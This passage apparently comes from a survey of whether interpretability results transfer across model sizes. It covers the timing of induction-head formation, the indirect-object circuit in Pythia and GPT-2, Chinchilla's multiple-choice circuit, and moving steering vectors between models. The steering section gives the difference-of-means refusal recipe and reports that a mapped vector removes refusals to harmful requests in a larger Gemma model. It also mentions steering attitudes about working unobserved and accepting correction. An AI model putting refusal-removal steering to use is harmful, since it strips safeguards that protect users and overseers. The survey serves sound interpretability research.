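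*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025), an earlier study by two of the same researchers, put the onset in Pythia at about 2 billion tokens. It defined onset as the first saved copy in which the score exceeds a set threshold. This dates the onset late, because the score crosses the threshold some time after it starts to climb, and the next copy may be saved later still. If a head starts to form at update 390 and crosses the threshold at update 600, the next saved copy is from update 1,000, which is 2.1 billion tokens into training. Other researchers had found that Pythia models of all sizes match human reading times best at about 2 billion tokens, and had mistakenly treated the number itself as important. Aoyama and Wilcox found the same peak at very different token counts in GPT-2 models with other batch sizes, and in most of their data it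 moved together with the formation of the heads.

Formation can also be dated to when the induction circuit reaches its final size, which is later still. *When Do Attention Circuits Form* (2026) puts this at about 6 billion tokens for a Pythia model with around a billion parameters. One family of models therefore has dates of 0.8, 2 and 6 billion tokens, which can all be correct because they use different definitions.

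The predicted formation time also depends on how formation is measured. Aoyama and colleagues fitted the law to four measures, including the prefix-matching score and the share of repeated tokens that the model guesses correctly. For Pythia's settings, the four fits give about 320 to 450 updates. But for a batch size of 16 and a context length of 64, the prefix-matching score gives 16,000 updates and the accuracy measure about 84,000, because the heads can attend to the right token long before the model's top guess is right. A forecaster who had not named the measure in advance could pick whichever result came closer.

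### The effect of the training text

The law has no term for the training text, although an induction head is only useful if the text contains repetition. Aoyama and colleagues tested the effect of repetition by changing the share of passages that contain a repeated pair of tokens. Fewer repeats made the heads form more slowly and end up weaker, but did not significantly change when they began to form. This may be why one law fits both the GPT-2 models and Pythia, even though their training texts repeat at different rates. In passages of 1,024 tokens, a token that recurs is followed by the same token as before about 54 percent of the time in Pythia's training text, compared with 14 percent in the web text used for the GPT-2 models.

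The team fitted a second formula to predict whether induction heads form at all. Using artificial text, they varied how often a token recurs (its frequency, f) and how often the recurring token is followed by the same token as before (its reliability). Heads formed when reliability was above about 0.156 × f^(−0.378). The formula fits the artificial data well, with a mean squared error of 0.019, but it does not carry over to web text. In passages of 64 tokens, the length used in the artificial experiments, the web text has a frequency of 0.17 and a reliability of 0.07. The formula requires a reliability of 0.30 at that frequency, yet models trained on such passages do form induction heads. One possible reason is that repeats in real text cluster in certain passages.

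### Previous-token heads and model size

Trott studied previous-token heads, which the study calls 1-back heads, in Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Pythia's developers trained nine copies of each size from different random seeds, 36 models in all. Trott ran 16 checkpoints of each model on ten English stories of about 1,000 words and measured the average share of attention that each head gave to the preceding token. The highest value in each model began to climb at around training step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step and fitted to all the models explained 95 percent of the variation. The trajectories of two models had an average correlation of 0.99 if they were the same size and 0.95 if they were different sizes.

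However, larger models started earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak, and all three trends were statistically significant. The slope for onset against the logarithm of parameter count was −0.18 (standard error 0.05). If Trott took logarithms of both the parameter count and the step, to the same base, this slope is an exponent like those in the law. The 410-million-parameter model would then start after a little over half as many updates as the 14-million-parameter model.

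This is compatible with the finding that size does not matter, despite the apparent contradiction. Given the standard error, Trott's exponent lies between about −0.28 and −0.08, which overlaps with the interval Aoyama and colleagues report for induction heads. The two studies also measure different heads over different sizes, and Trott's smallest model, which lags the most, is smaller than any in the law's data.

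The definition of onset may explain more of the difference. Trott dates the onset to the first step at which attention is rising faster than a threshold, averaged over a range of thresholds. A steeper climb passes such thresholds sooner, so larger models could begin at the same time as smaller ones and still appear to begin earlier. Suppose two models both start to climb at update 400, and their attention scores rise by 0.2 and 0.4 per doubling of updates. If a researcher dates the onset to a score of 0.3, the first model gets a date of about 1,130 updates and the second about 670. The three-line method is meant to separate the start of the climb from its steepness.

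The two sets of dates also can't be combined directly. An induction head needs a previous-token head, but the law puts the start of induction heads in Pythia at 0.8 billion tokens, while Trott puts the emergence of previous-token heads at about 2 billion. Taken literally, these dates mean that previous-token heads form after the induction heads that depend on them. More likely, the two studies date different stages of a gradual process.

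Trott's design is the stronger one for isolating the effect of size, because the models differ in little besides size and each size has nine copies. Its weakness is that it defines the heads by where they attend and never tests what they contribute to the output. Taking the two studies together, I think size has at most a modest effect on timing, while batch size and context length can change it twentyfold. This supports a limited kind of continuity, since a small model trained with the target's batch size and context length should be a fair guide to when the target's induction heads form.

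### Outside the fitted range

The law fits worst at the large batches and long contexts used in large training runs, where it predicts onsets that are too early. In the table, doubling the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens should have cut the number of updates by 35 percent but cut it by 11 percent. Raising the batch size from 128 to 512 should have cut it by 40 percent but cut it by 16 percent. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that extra tokens per update stop helping beyond some point, while a longer context keeps making the right earlier token harder to find. They say that the law may apply only before that point.

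The small models from 2022 were not used to fit the law, so they can test it. They had a context length of 8,192 and used about a million tokens per update, which implies a batch size of about 128. The law predicts an onset at 0.37 billion tokens, but Olsson and colleagues saw the abrupt change at 1 to 3 billion, about three to eight times later. They saved a copy of each model every 50 updates, which is too often for the spacing to explain the gap. Part of the gap comes from the definition of onset, because they located the change by when the models got better at using earlier text. Another likely cause is that they raised the learning rate gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens, while Aoyama's team did so over the first 10 million. The law has no term for the learning rate, and the onset it predicts falls in the first quarter of those 1.5 billion tokens.

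*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) tests a formula of this kind on new data, but for a different ability, keeping track of which item in a prompt goes with which. In small transformers trained on this task, the median number of training steps before the ability formed grew as 766 × K^2.58, where K is the number of pairings to track. A second set of runs, examined only after this fit was fixed, also followed a power law but with a lower exponent, giving 667 × K^2.12. At K = 8 the two formulas give about 164,000 and 55,000 steps, a threefold difference. Both fits exclude runs in which the ability never formed.

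No one has tested the induction-head law this way, although a test would take little compute. Induction heads form within the first 1 percent of a long training run, so a forecaster would know the result almost at once. The developer would have to save copies of the model early and often, which few do. The first public copies of OLMo, another open family, were saved after 4 billion tokens of training, when the heads had probably already formed.

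## Comparing circuits across the Pythia models

An induction head does one simple job, but many questions about large models concern longer procedures in which several kinds of head depend on one another. Continuity for such a procedure means that the whole chain of heads persists as models grow. The standard example is the chain that picks the right name in a sentence about two people.

### The indirect-object task

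"When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". A simple rule is to find the names, notice which one occurs twice, and choose the other. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model with about 120 million parameters, completes such sentences. Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads.

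At the second "John", duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that the name has appeared before. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) move this information to the last token, where it makes later heads attend less to "John". Name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output. Copy-suppression heads lower the score of names that already occur in the text. In GPT-2 Small this includes the right name, so these heads slightly hurt the model's performance.

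Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for this chain in Pythia. They treated each model as a graph of heads and MLPs, with the connections between them as edges. They paired every sentence with a corrupted version in which Mary does the giving, so that the right answer becomes "John". For each edge, they used a fast approximate method to estimate how much worse the model would do if that edge carried its value from the corrupted sentence. They then searched among the edges with the largest estimated effects for the smallest set that preserved at least 80 percent of the full model's performance, measured as its score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".

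Keeping the circuit and corrupting everything else tests the circuit's sufficiency, also called faithfulness. The search allowed a circuit at most 5 percent of a model's edges, so the test corrupts at least 95 percent of them. The test does not show that the circuit is complete, because a model can have backup heads that take over only when the main ones fail.

### What Tigges and colleagues found

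The team found circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at 154 saved copies of each model over 300 billion tokens of training. Besides the name task, they used three others:

- choosing "he" or "she" to match a name mentioned earlier
- completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32
- choosing "are" over "is" after "The keys on the cabinet"

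Models of different sizes learned each task after a similar amount of text. Name-mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens at every size, and induction heads soon after 2 billion. This fits the timing law, in which model size matters little. On the name task, however, the models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned about as slowly as the 160-million one. Someone extrapolating from the smaller models would have expected the two largest to learn fastest.

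To compare algorithms, the team measured what share of each step's effect comes from heads of the expected type. For the last step, they added up the direct effects of the name-mover and copy-suppression heads on the answer and divided by the direct effects of all heads. They did the same for the S-inhibition heads' effect on the name movers, and for the effect of duplicate-token and induction heads on the S-inhibition heads. In every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the scores were generally above 50 percent, and those for the last step were above 70 percent. The scores stayed level through training even though individual heads changed roles. In the 160-million model, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at about 30 billion, and other heads took its place.

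A score of 50 percent means that half of the effect comes from heads that fit none of the expected types. The criterion for the first step is also loose, because it counts any head whose induction or duplicate-token score is above average. If a third of a model's heads are above average, about a third of the effect will come from them by chance. The 70 percent for the last step is better evidence, because a head that does not copy would almost never meet the criterion for a name mover. To meet it, a head had to place the name it attends to among its five strongest output tokens, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000, in more than a tenth of the samples.

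The circuits also differed between sizes. The 160-million-parameter model's circuit has no duplicate-token heads, while the larger models' circuits do. In Pythia the copy-suppression heads help with the name task by lowering the score of the wrong name, so a forecaster who relied on GPT-2 Small would have predicted the wrong sign for their effect. Larger models tended to use larger circuits. The correlation between model size and circuit size was 0.72 for the name and agreement tasks, 0.9 for the year task and 0.6 for the pronoun task. With only six model sizes, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5 percent level, so only the year task's correlation is significant.

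### Why this evidence is retrospective

Tigges and colleagues took their head types, and the tests for recognizing them, from earlier studies of other models rather than inventing them to fit Pythia. However, they chose their own thresholds and stated the claim of consistency only after working out the circuits. They call the agreement across sizes surprising in their abstract, so they evidently had not predicted it. The algorithm scores cover only the name task, so the claim that algorithms carry over depends on one algorithm. Two of the other three tasks depend mostly on MLPs, whose roles researchers understand less well.

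The choice of tasks favors continuity too. The team needed tasks that even small models can do, because a model that can't do a task has no circuit for it to compare. A task that a 160-million-parameter model can do probably has a short solution, so there is little reason for larger models to solve it differently. The sample therefore excludes abilities that appear only in large models, where new mechanisms are most likely. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that more complex tasks may show different trends. The Pythia models also share a design and a training text, which removes the differences that usually separate one commercial model from the next.

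The team left the 6.9-billion-parameter and 12-billion-parameter models out of the circuit search to save compute. A forecast for these two, based on the smaller models' scores and recorded before anyone ran the search on them, would have been a blind prediction.

### A GPT-2 circuit in a larger model and a second task

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick looked for the name circuit in GPT-2 Medium, which has about three times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small. They found all of its head types there, but one behaved differently. Wang's team had found that the heads that work against the right answer in GPT-2 Small attend to all the names, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the corresponding head attends only to the repeated name and lowers its score, and it contributes more to the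 right answer than any other head. The Pythia models resemble GPT-2 Medium in this respect.

In the second task, the model reads about, for example, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and must name the color of the pencil. GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three colors but was right only 49.6 percent of the time. Of the 32 heads in either its circuit for this task or its circuit for names, 25 are in both. The main difference is that the color circuit has content-gatherer heads, which point the mover heads toward the right object, in place of the S-inhibition heads, which point them away from the wrong name. The inhibition heads are active on the color task, but they spread their attention over all the colors.

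Merullo and colleagues reasoned that these heads would help if they attended to the right places. They forced three inhibition heads and the head that lowers scores to attend to the two wrong colors. Accuracy rose to 93.7 percent, and the model made no new mistakes. Part of this gain is unsurprising, since the intervention supplied the information about which colors were wrong. The change in the mover heads is more informative. The researchers had not touched these heads, but they paid less attention to the wrong colors after the intervention, as the circuit from the name task implies. This prediction could have failed, but it went from one task to another within the same model. The step from the smaller model to the larger one was retrospective.

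### Multiple-choice answering in Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how a far larger model, DeepMind's Chinchilla, turns an answer it knows into the right letter, A, B, C or D. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads. On MMLU, the knowledge test that Marin also uses, it chose the right letter 68 percent of the time. The 7-billion and 1-billion versions scored 26 and 25 percent, no better than guessing. The 7-billion version could not choose the right letter even when the questions required no knowledge.

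The standard techniques carried over to the large model, where they identified 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) that account for 80 percent of the direct effects in favor of the right letter. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all 45 with those the components produced on a question with a different answer, the model mostly gave that answer. But the small models lack the ability, so they had no circuit to compare with this one. The result is evidence that researchers can study large models with tools built for small ones, which is a weaker claim than mechanistic continuity.

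The team had also considered a mechanism like the one in induction heads, in which the model attaches each letter to the text of its answer and then looks up the right text. The attention patterns ruled this out. The heads that produce the answer attend to the letters themselves, after content-gatherer heads have brought information about the right text to the last token. So a natural guess from small models was wrong. On the other hand, Merullo and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 Medium, a much smaller model, that behave like Chinchilla's content gatherers, and named them after those heads.

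The heads seemed to look for "the Nth item in a list", but this explanation held only in part. When the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, it accounted for only a third to a half of the effect. With the numbers 1 to 4, the model did the task poorly and the heads contributed almost nothing.

### Comparisons up to 32 billion parameters

*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026), the largest recent comparison, studies subspaces, which are small sets of directions in a model's activations, instead of heads. It covers six models, from GPT-2 Small to a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters. For the name task, all six use one subspace at the repeated name, 25 to 50 percent of the way through the layers, and another at the last token, 72 to 88 percent of the way through. Together, the two subspaces have 16 to 143 dimensions, less than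 5 percent of the model's activation dimensions. On sentences with new names and wordings, keeping only these subspaces preserved the right answer, reversing either one reversed the answer, and removing both brought the model close to chance.

Six layers picked at random would all fall within one quarter of the stack only about once in 200 tries, so the agreement in depth is probably real, although three of the six models are GPT-2 siblings. Schiffman also fitted a matrix for each model that predicts the activity at the last token from the activity at the repeated name. When Schiffman swapped the activity at the name, the target model's own matrix explained 77 percent of the resulting change at the last token. A matrix transferred from another model explained 60 percent on average, and none when the map used to transfer it was shuffled. This is the best evidence so far that the name algorithm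 carries over to much larger models, but it is retrospective, and transferring the matrix requires fitting a map to the target's activations.

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports similar agreement for arithmetic in Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Each model uses one circuit for sums written in symbols, code and words.

Results for individual heads are less consistent. In Qwen2.5, Venkatesh found that the most important head for the name task is in the last layer of the 0.5-billion-parameter model but in the first layer of the 1.5-billion and 7-billion models. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that models of about a billion parameters from different families differ even in the type of attention pattern that carries the name signal. Differences in design and training can therefore change the heads even among models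 of similar size.

Researchers also disagree about whether circuits grow with model size. Venkatesh had to ablate five heads to ruin the name task in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, two in the 1.4-billion model and three in the 6.9-billion model, so the number did not grow. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports 11 heads in the induction circuit of the 410-million model and only 3 in that of the 1-billion model. Tigges and colleagues counted every component needed to preserve a behavior. That count can grow with model size even while the number of heads whose loss ruins the behavior stays small.

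*Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* comes closest to predicting a larger model's circuit, but the researchers had to tune its score-converting matrix on that model. In one test, they tuned the matrix only on other tasks and then applied it to the name task. They scored a predicted circuit by keeping its top-ranked components, corrupting the rest and measuring how much of the model's performance remained, averaged over circuits of every size. A score of 1 means performance roughly matches the whole model's, and an untrained random matrix scores 0.25.

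| Source and target | Predicted circuit's score | Score of a circuit found in the target itself |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1 to 3 billion parameters | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3, 1 to 8 billion | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3, 3 to 8 billion | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 3 billion | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 to 3 billion | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| GPT-2, Small to Medium | 0.25 | 1.42 |

The prediction from the 3-billion to the 8-billion-parameter Llama model succeeded. In the first row the prediction beats the target's own circuit, but that circuit is hardly better than chance. In GPT-2 the method failed completely, and it did no better (0.22) when the researchers tuned the matrix on the name task. Yet Merullo and colleagues had found the same head types in both GPT-2 models by hand, so an algorithm can apparently carry over between models even when a map between their components fails. A rule that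 matched components only by their relative depth also scored 0.25 on all six tasks in the Llama test.

### Overlap scores and luck

To compare a predicted circuit with the one found, researchers can count shared heads. Mechanistic Validity's *D07 — Cross-Scale Transfer*, part of an online framework for checking interpretability claims, defines

overlap = (heads in both the predicted and the found circuit) / (heads in the found circuit),

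where a prediction can be as broad as "the name-mover heads at relative depth 0.6 to 0.8". It reads an overlap above 70 percent as a sign that the circuit does not depend on scale, 40 to 70 percent as a sign that the core carries over, and below 30 percent as a sign that the circuit is specific to one size. It gives no chance level, and without one these numbers mean little.

Suppose a forecaster predicts that the name circuit of the 6.9-billion Pythia model lies between 60 and 80 percent of the way up the stack. This band holds 20 percent of the model's 1,024 heads, or about 205. If the circuit has 30 heads scattered at random, the band catches 30 × 0.2 = 6 of them on average, so the expected overlap from luck alone is 20 percent. An overlap of 40 percent, or 12 heads, would happen by luck a little less than once in 100 tries. But a band that covers half the stack gets 50 percent by luck,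 which the framework would read as a core that carries over, and a forecaster who names every head gets 100 percent. A simple correction is

corrected overlap = (overlap − p) / (1 − p),

where p is the share of all the model's heads that the forecaster named. It is 0 at the level of luck and 1 for a complete match. An overlap of 60 percent becomes 0.5 if the forecaster named 20 percent of the heads, and 0.2 if she named half of them.

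By this standard, the name and color circuits in GPT-2 Medium overlap far more than expected by chance. The circuits have 29 and 28 heads, and Merullo and colleagues found that they share 25. Two random sets of those sizes from the model's 384 heads would share about two.

Random placement is too easy a baseline, however, because some components matter for almost everything a model does. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for different tasks within the same model, including addition, science questions and the name task. When each circuit consisted of the top 5 percent of components, the components shared across tasks made up 38 to 61 percent of the combined circuits. With the top 10 percent, their share reached 83 and 88 percent in two Gemma models. Most of these shared components are MLPs. A forecaster should therefore also compare the prediction with the target's circuit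 for an unrelated task. If a predicted name circuit overlaps 60 percent with the target's name circuit and 55 percent with its addition circuit, the prediction captures little that is specific to the name task.

### Several circuits for one behavior

Overlap scores assume that the target has one circuit to find. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on a network small enough to search completely. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and they trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly. They also tested two algorithms as explanations of the network, and each fitted it exactly in many places.

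Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found the same ambiguity in the Pythia language models as in toy networks. They had the models continue repeated text, as induction heads do, and varied only how common the repeated tokens are in the training text. An automatic method extracted 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges, and those for rare tokens were larger. Even repeated runs on tokens from the same frequency range gave different circuits.

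The differences did not matter, since edges found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most frequency ranges recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two separate rules, and the tests found two mechanisms. They also found that the common shortcut of keeping all the outgoing connections of each selected component, instead of only the selected edges, can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

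In larger models, the wording of the prompts visibly affects the results. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) extracted name circuits from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. A circuit found on sentences with two people scored 0.93 on those sentences but 0.63 on sentences with three.

These results make both failed and successful matches weaker evidence about whether two models share a mechanism. If a predicted circuit shares only 40 percent of its edges with the target's, the cause could be a different mechanism or variation between runs of the extraction software. A forecaster therefore needs to know how well two extractions from the target agree. Even if the match is good, a different algorithm might fit both models just as well.

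Méloux and colleagues discuss dropping the requirement that an explanation be unique and requiring only that it predict behavior or let people control it. A continuity claim about the name task could then be that reversing the signal at the repeated name will make the larger model choose the wrong name. The truth of that claim doesn't depend on which circuit the software returns, and Schiffman's interventions have confirmed it in models from 124 million to 32 billion parameters.

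## Moving steering vectors from a small model to a larger one

Researchers can test a prediction about an intervention by checking whether the larger model's behavior changes as expected, without matching heads or circuits between models. Steering vectors are the interventions they most often transfer. A researcher finds a direction that changes the small model's behavior, converts it into a direction in the larger model's activations, and sees whether the larger model changes in the same way.

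### How to make and apply a steering vector

The usual recipe needs two sets of prompts, for example requests that the model refuses and requests that it answers. The researcher records the activation at the last token of every prompt, at one layer, and takes the difference between the averages:

v = (average activation on refused prompts) − (average activation on answered prompts).

To steer, she divides v by its length and adds it to the activations at that layer while the model writes:

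h′ = h + α × v / ‖v‖.

The number α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes the model the other way.

Suppose an activation has only three numbers, and the two averages are (4, 1, 3) and (1, 1, −1). Then v is (3, 0, 4), its length is 5, and the direction to add is (0.6, 0, 0.8). At a strength of 5, the activation (1, 2, 2) becomes (4, 2, 6). If later layers produce refusal in proportion to the sum of the first and third numbers, that sum rises from 3 to 10, while the second number, which might carry the topic of the request, stays at 2. In a real model, an activation has thousands of numbers and many more layers process the change, so researchers have to measure the effect.

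The same steering strength can have very different effects in two models, because their activations can differ in length. A strength of 5 overwhelms the activation (1, 2, 2), which has a length of 3, but is a modest change in a model whose activations have a length of 30. Some researchers therefore set the strength as a fraction of the activation's length.

### The transferability hypothesis

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, offer a reason why a small model's vectors might work in a larger one. They suppose that models with the same tokenizer and training text learn one common set of features, and that each model stores these features in its own, smaller space. If the same features are active in both models on a given text, a single formula should turn the source model's activation into the target's:

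h(target) ≈ A × h(source) + p,

where A is a matrix and p is a fixed list of numbers. Together they make an affine map. To find it, the team ran both models on the same text and chose the A and p that brought the two sides closest on average. For the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, they used ten million tokens of general text. The matrix has 2,304 × 3,584 entries, or about 8.3 million.

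Because the 2-billion-parameter model's space has only 2,304 dimensions, the map can reach at most 2,304 of the larger model's 3,584. If the larger model has learned something new and stores it in the other 1,280, no vector from the small model can steer what it stores there.

Bello and colleagues compared two lists of 16,384 feature directions, one for each Gemma model, as evidence for a shared space. The lists came from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations from a few directions at a time. The best linear map from the larger model's list to the smaller one's had a total error of about 114, far less than the same procedure gave for random matrices.

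I don't think this comparison shows much. The order of features in each list is arbitrary, so the 500th feature in one need not correspond to the 500th in the other. If every direction has length 1, as is usual, the smaller model's list has a total size of √16,384 = 128. Fitting it to 3,584 columns of unrelated numbers would leave an error of about 128 × √(1 − 3,584/16,384), or 113. The random matrices may have done worse only because their entries were larger.

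Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, fitted maps between models in the Qwen3 family. The best linear map from the 1.7-billion-parameter model explained 44 percent of the variation in the 8-billion model's activations at a matching depth, and 50 percent for a 30-billion model. Nonlinear maps did only slightly better, at 47 and 51 percent. The best maps from the small model therefore left about half of the variation in the larger models' activations unexplained.

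### From 2 to 9 billion parameters

Bello and colleagues tested their maps in three ways. First, they used features for capital letters, dogs and French from the small Gemma model to steer the larger one. In one example, a passage about people's fear of change turned into one about a dog-catcher.

The second test used refusal. Researchers have found a similar refusal direction in many chat models. The team made the vector from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, then had GPT-4.1 rate the steered model's answers to harmful requests. The mapped vector removed refusals about as well as the larger model's own vector. Each score is an average over only 15 answers, so its standard error could be as large as 13 percentage points. The team also searched over layers and strengths, and trained the map only after finding a pair of layers that worked in both models.

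For the third test, the team used 13 sets of multiple-choice questions about the model's attitudes, such as whether it would rather work unobserved. They measured how strongly the 9-billion model preferred one answer over the other on each question, both under the mapped vector and under its own vector, and correlated the two sets of preferences. The median correlation was 0.89, with a range from 0.73 for preferring quick rewards to 0.98 for the belief that humans are not watching. Some topics that matter for safety had lower correlations, including accepting correction and one test of the model's awareness of what it is, both at 0.81.

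These correlations lack a baseline. Suppose the unsteered model's preferences on three questions are 5, 0 and −5. If its own vector adds 1 to each and the mapped vector does nothing, the correlation between the two sets of steered preferences is still 1. The team also reports small average errors between the two sets, but these are hard to judge without knowing how much steering shifted the preferences. A random direction sent through the same map would have been a useful comparison.

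The team's formula also adds p to the mapped steering vector. A steering vector is a difference between two averages, so p should cancel, and Vitenko leaves it out. Adding it puts the same component into every mapped vector, whatever the behavior. Bello and colleagues leave open at what scale the maps break down, and they note that another group, working at the same time, got mixed or negative results with affine maps.

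### From 1.7 to 235 billion parameters

Vitenko tested a much larger jump. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and they often stop to recheck it with a phrase like "Wait". Vitenko made a steering vector in the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that pushes it to carry on instead. The vector came from activations at 35 points in one solution to a competition problem, each where the model was about to recheck its work. A trained tool described each activation in words. Vitenko replaced the part of each description that predicted what came next with a prediction of an ordinary next step, and the tool turned both versions back into activations. The steering vector is the average difference between the two versions. When steering, Vitenko added it at every paragraph break after the first 256 tokens.

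For each larger model, Vitenko fitted a map on about 46,700 matching positions and steered at the same relative depth, about 70 percent of the way through the layers. The table shows the results on 400 mathematics questions, and its last column shows the accuracy change on 128 harder competition problems.

| Model (parameters) | Strength, as a multiple of activation length | Tokens saved | Doubting paragraphs removed | Accuracy change (points) | Accuracy change on hard problems (points) |
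|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion (source) | 1.00 | 30.2% | 89.4% | −2.1 | −7.0 |
| 8 billion | 0.75 | 31.9% | 92.0% | −0.1 | −3.2 |
| 30 billion, 3 billion active | 0.75 | 30.2% | 87.9% | −0.6 | −5.4 |
| 235 billion, 22 billion active | 1.50 | 35.1% | 91.3% | −0.8 | −5.6 |

Vitenko set three criteria for success before the test. Each larger model's token savings had to be within five points of the source model's, at least 85 percent of the paragraphs expressing doubt had to disappear, and accuracy could fall by at most one point more than it did in the source model. All three larger models passed, although the largest did so narrowly, with savings 4.9 points above the source model's.

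The first pass mark is weaker than it looks because the match in savings is partly a result of tuning. For each target model, Vitenko used separate practice questions to choose the steering strength whose saving came closest to the source model's, provided accuracy held up. The drop in doubting paragraphs is more persuasive because Vitenko did not tune for it.

The controls are good evidence that the direction matters. Random directions sent through the same maps made the answers 3.5 to 7.2 percent longer. Vitenko also built more conventional vectors from the activations of the 8-billion and 30-billion-parameter models themselves. These shortened the answers by 27 and 26 percent, less than the vector from the small model did.

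Steering's side effects in the small model were also a fair guide to its side effects in the larger ones. The larger models answered 98 to 99 percent of the 400 questions correctly without steering, so those questions were unlikely to reveal damage. On the competition problems, steering reduced every model's accuracy, and only the 8-billion-parameter model clearly lost less than the small model.

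### How a fitted map can create agreement

Like Schiffman's map for the name task, these maps depend on the target model's own activations. The text Vitenko used to fit them even included the larger models' reasoning at paragraph breaks, where the steering takes place.

Suppose the small model has a direction for violent words but none for harm, while the larger model has a direction for harm. Violent words and harm usually appear together in ordinary text, so the fitted map will learn to turn the first direction into the second. If a researcher uses the map to move the small model's "refusal" vector, it will make the larger model refuse. This shows only that the small model's direction is correlated with an effective direction in the larger one, but she may conclude that refusal works the same way in both models.

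The transfer is still a real finding, because Bello and colleagues fitted their maps on general text rather than on the behaviors they tested, and in Vitenko's study mapping a random direction did not produce a working steering vector. But it does not establish mechanistic continuity, because the larger model could use the mapped direction in a different computation.

Steering vectors can be moved without conversion between versions of a model that have the same number of layers and the same width. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) tests this by training vectors that improve a model's mathematics and swapping them between its base, instruction-following and mathematical versions. The models were Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. On a scale where 0 is no steering and 1 is the effect of the model's own vectors, the 14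 swaps ranged from −0.34 to 0.94, with a median of about 0.34.

The results also depended on the direction of the swap. In the 1.5-billion-parameter family, vectors from the basic model kept 94 percent of their effect in the instruction-following model, but vectors moved the other way kept only 38 percent. These vectors differ from Vitenko's because Sinii and colleagues trained them by reinforcement learning and added them at every layer. Even so, if a typical swap between close relatives loses two thirds of the effect, the fitted map is probably responsible for much of the apparent success when a vector seems to move almost perfectly between models of different sizes.

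A random direction can also be too weak a control. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared vectors of equal length in a Llama model and a Qwen model. In Llama, only the vector for the intended task had a large effect (0.82, against at most 0.09 for the others). In Qwen, the intended vector scored 0.54 and a random one 0.18, but three other structured directions scored 0.61 to 0.67. Testing only the random direction would have wrongly suggested that the Qwen effect was specific to the task.

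### A forecast that needs no map

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tried to predict which concepts a model will respond to steering on at all. The method applies the model's final output step to the activation at each layer. A concept's score is the share of prompts on which the right answer ranks first, at the layer where that share is highest. Billa calculated this score for 24 pairs of opposites, such as Europe and Asia or even and odd.

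Scores from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model ranked the concepts in nearly the same order as their steering effects in a 7-billion Qwen model (a rank correlation of 0.88) and an 8-billion Llama model (0.85). A forecaster could produce this ranking before the larger model exists. However, Billa had measured all the models, so the comparison is retrospective. The steering vectors themselves also came from the larger models.

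Part of the agreement also comes from the many concepts that score near zero and barely respond to steering. When Billa scored and steered the same model and excluded concepts that scored 0.1 or less, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.50 in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, but only from 0.91 to 0.84 in the Llama model.

### Whether steering changes with size

To forecast the size of an effect, researchers need to know how steering changes as models grow, and the published results conflict.

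Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, found that steering weakens with size. They steered Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about refusal, and fitted the peak effect with

y = 0.081 + 2.4 × e^(−0.42x),

where x is the number of parameters in billions. This gives about 0.21, 0.09 and 0.08 for the three models. A curve with three adjustable constants can usually pass through any three points that fall and level off, so the close fit is not evidence for the formula. For a 1-billion model it gives 1.66, which is impossible if y is a change in probability.

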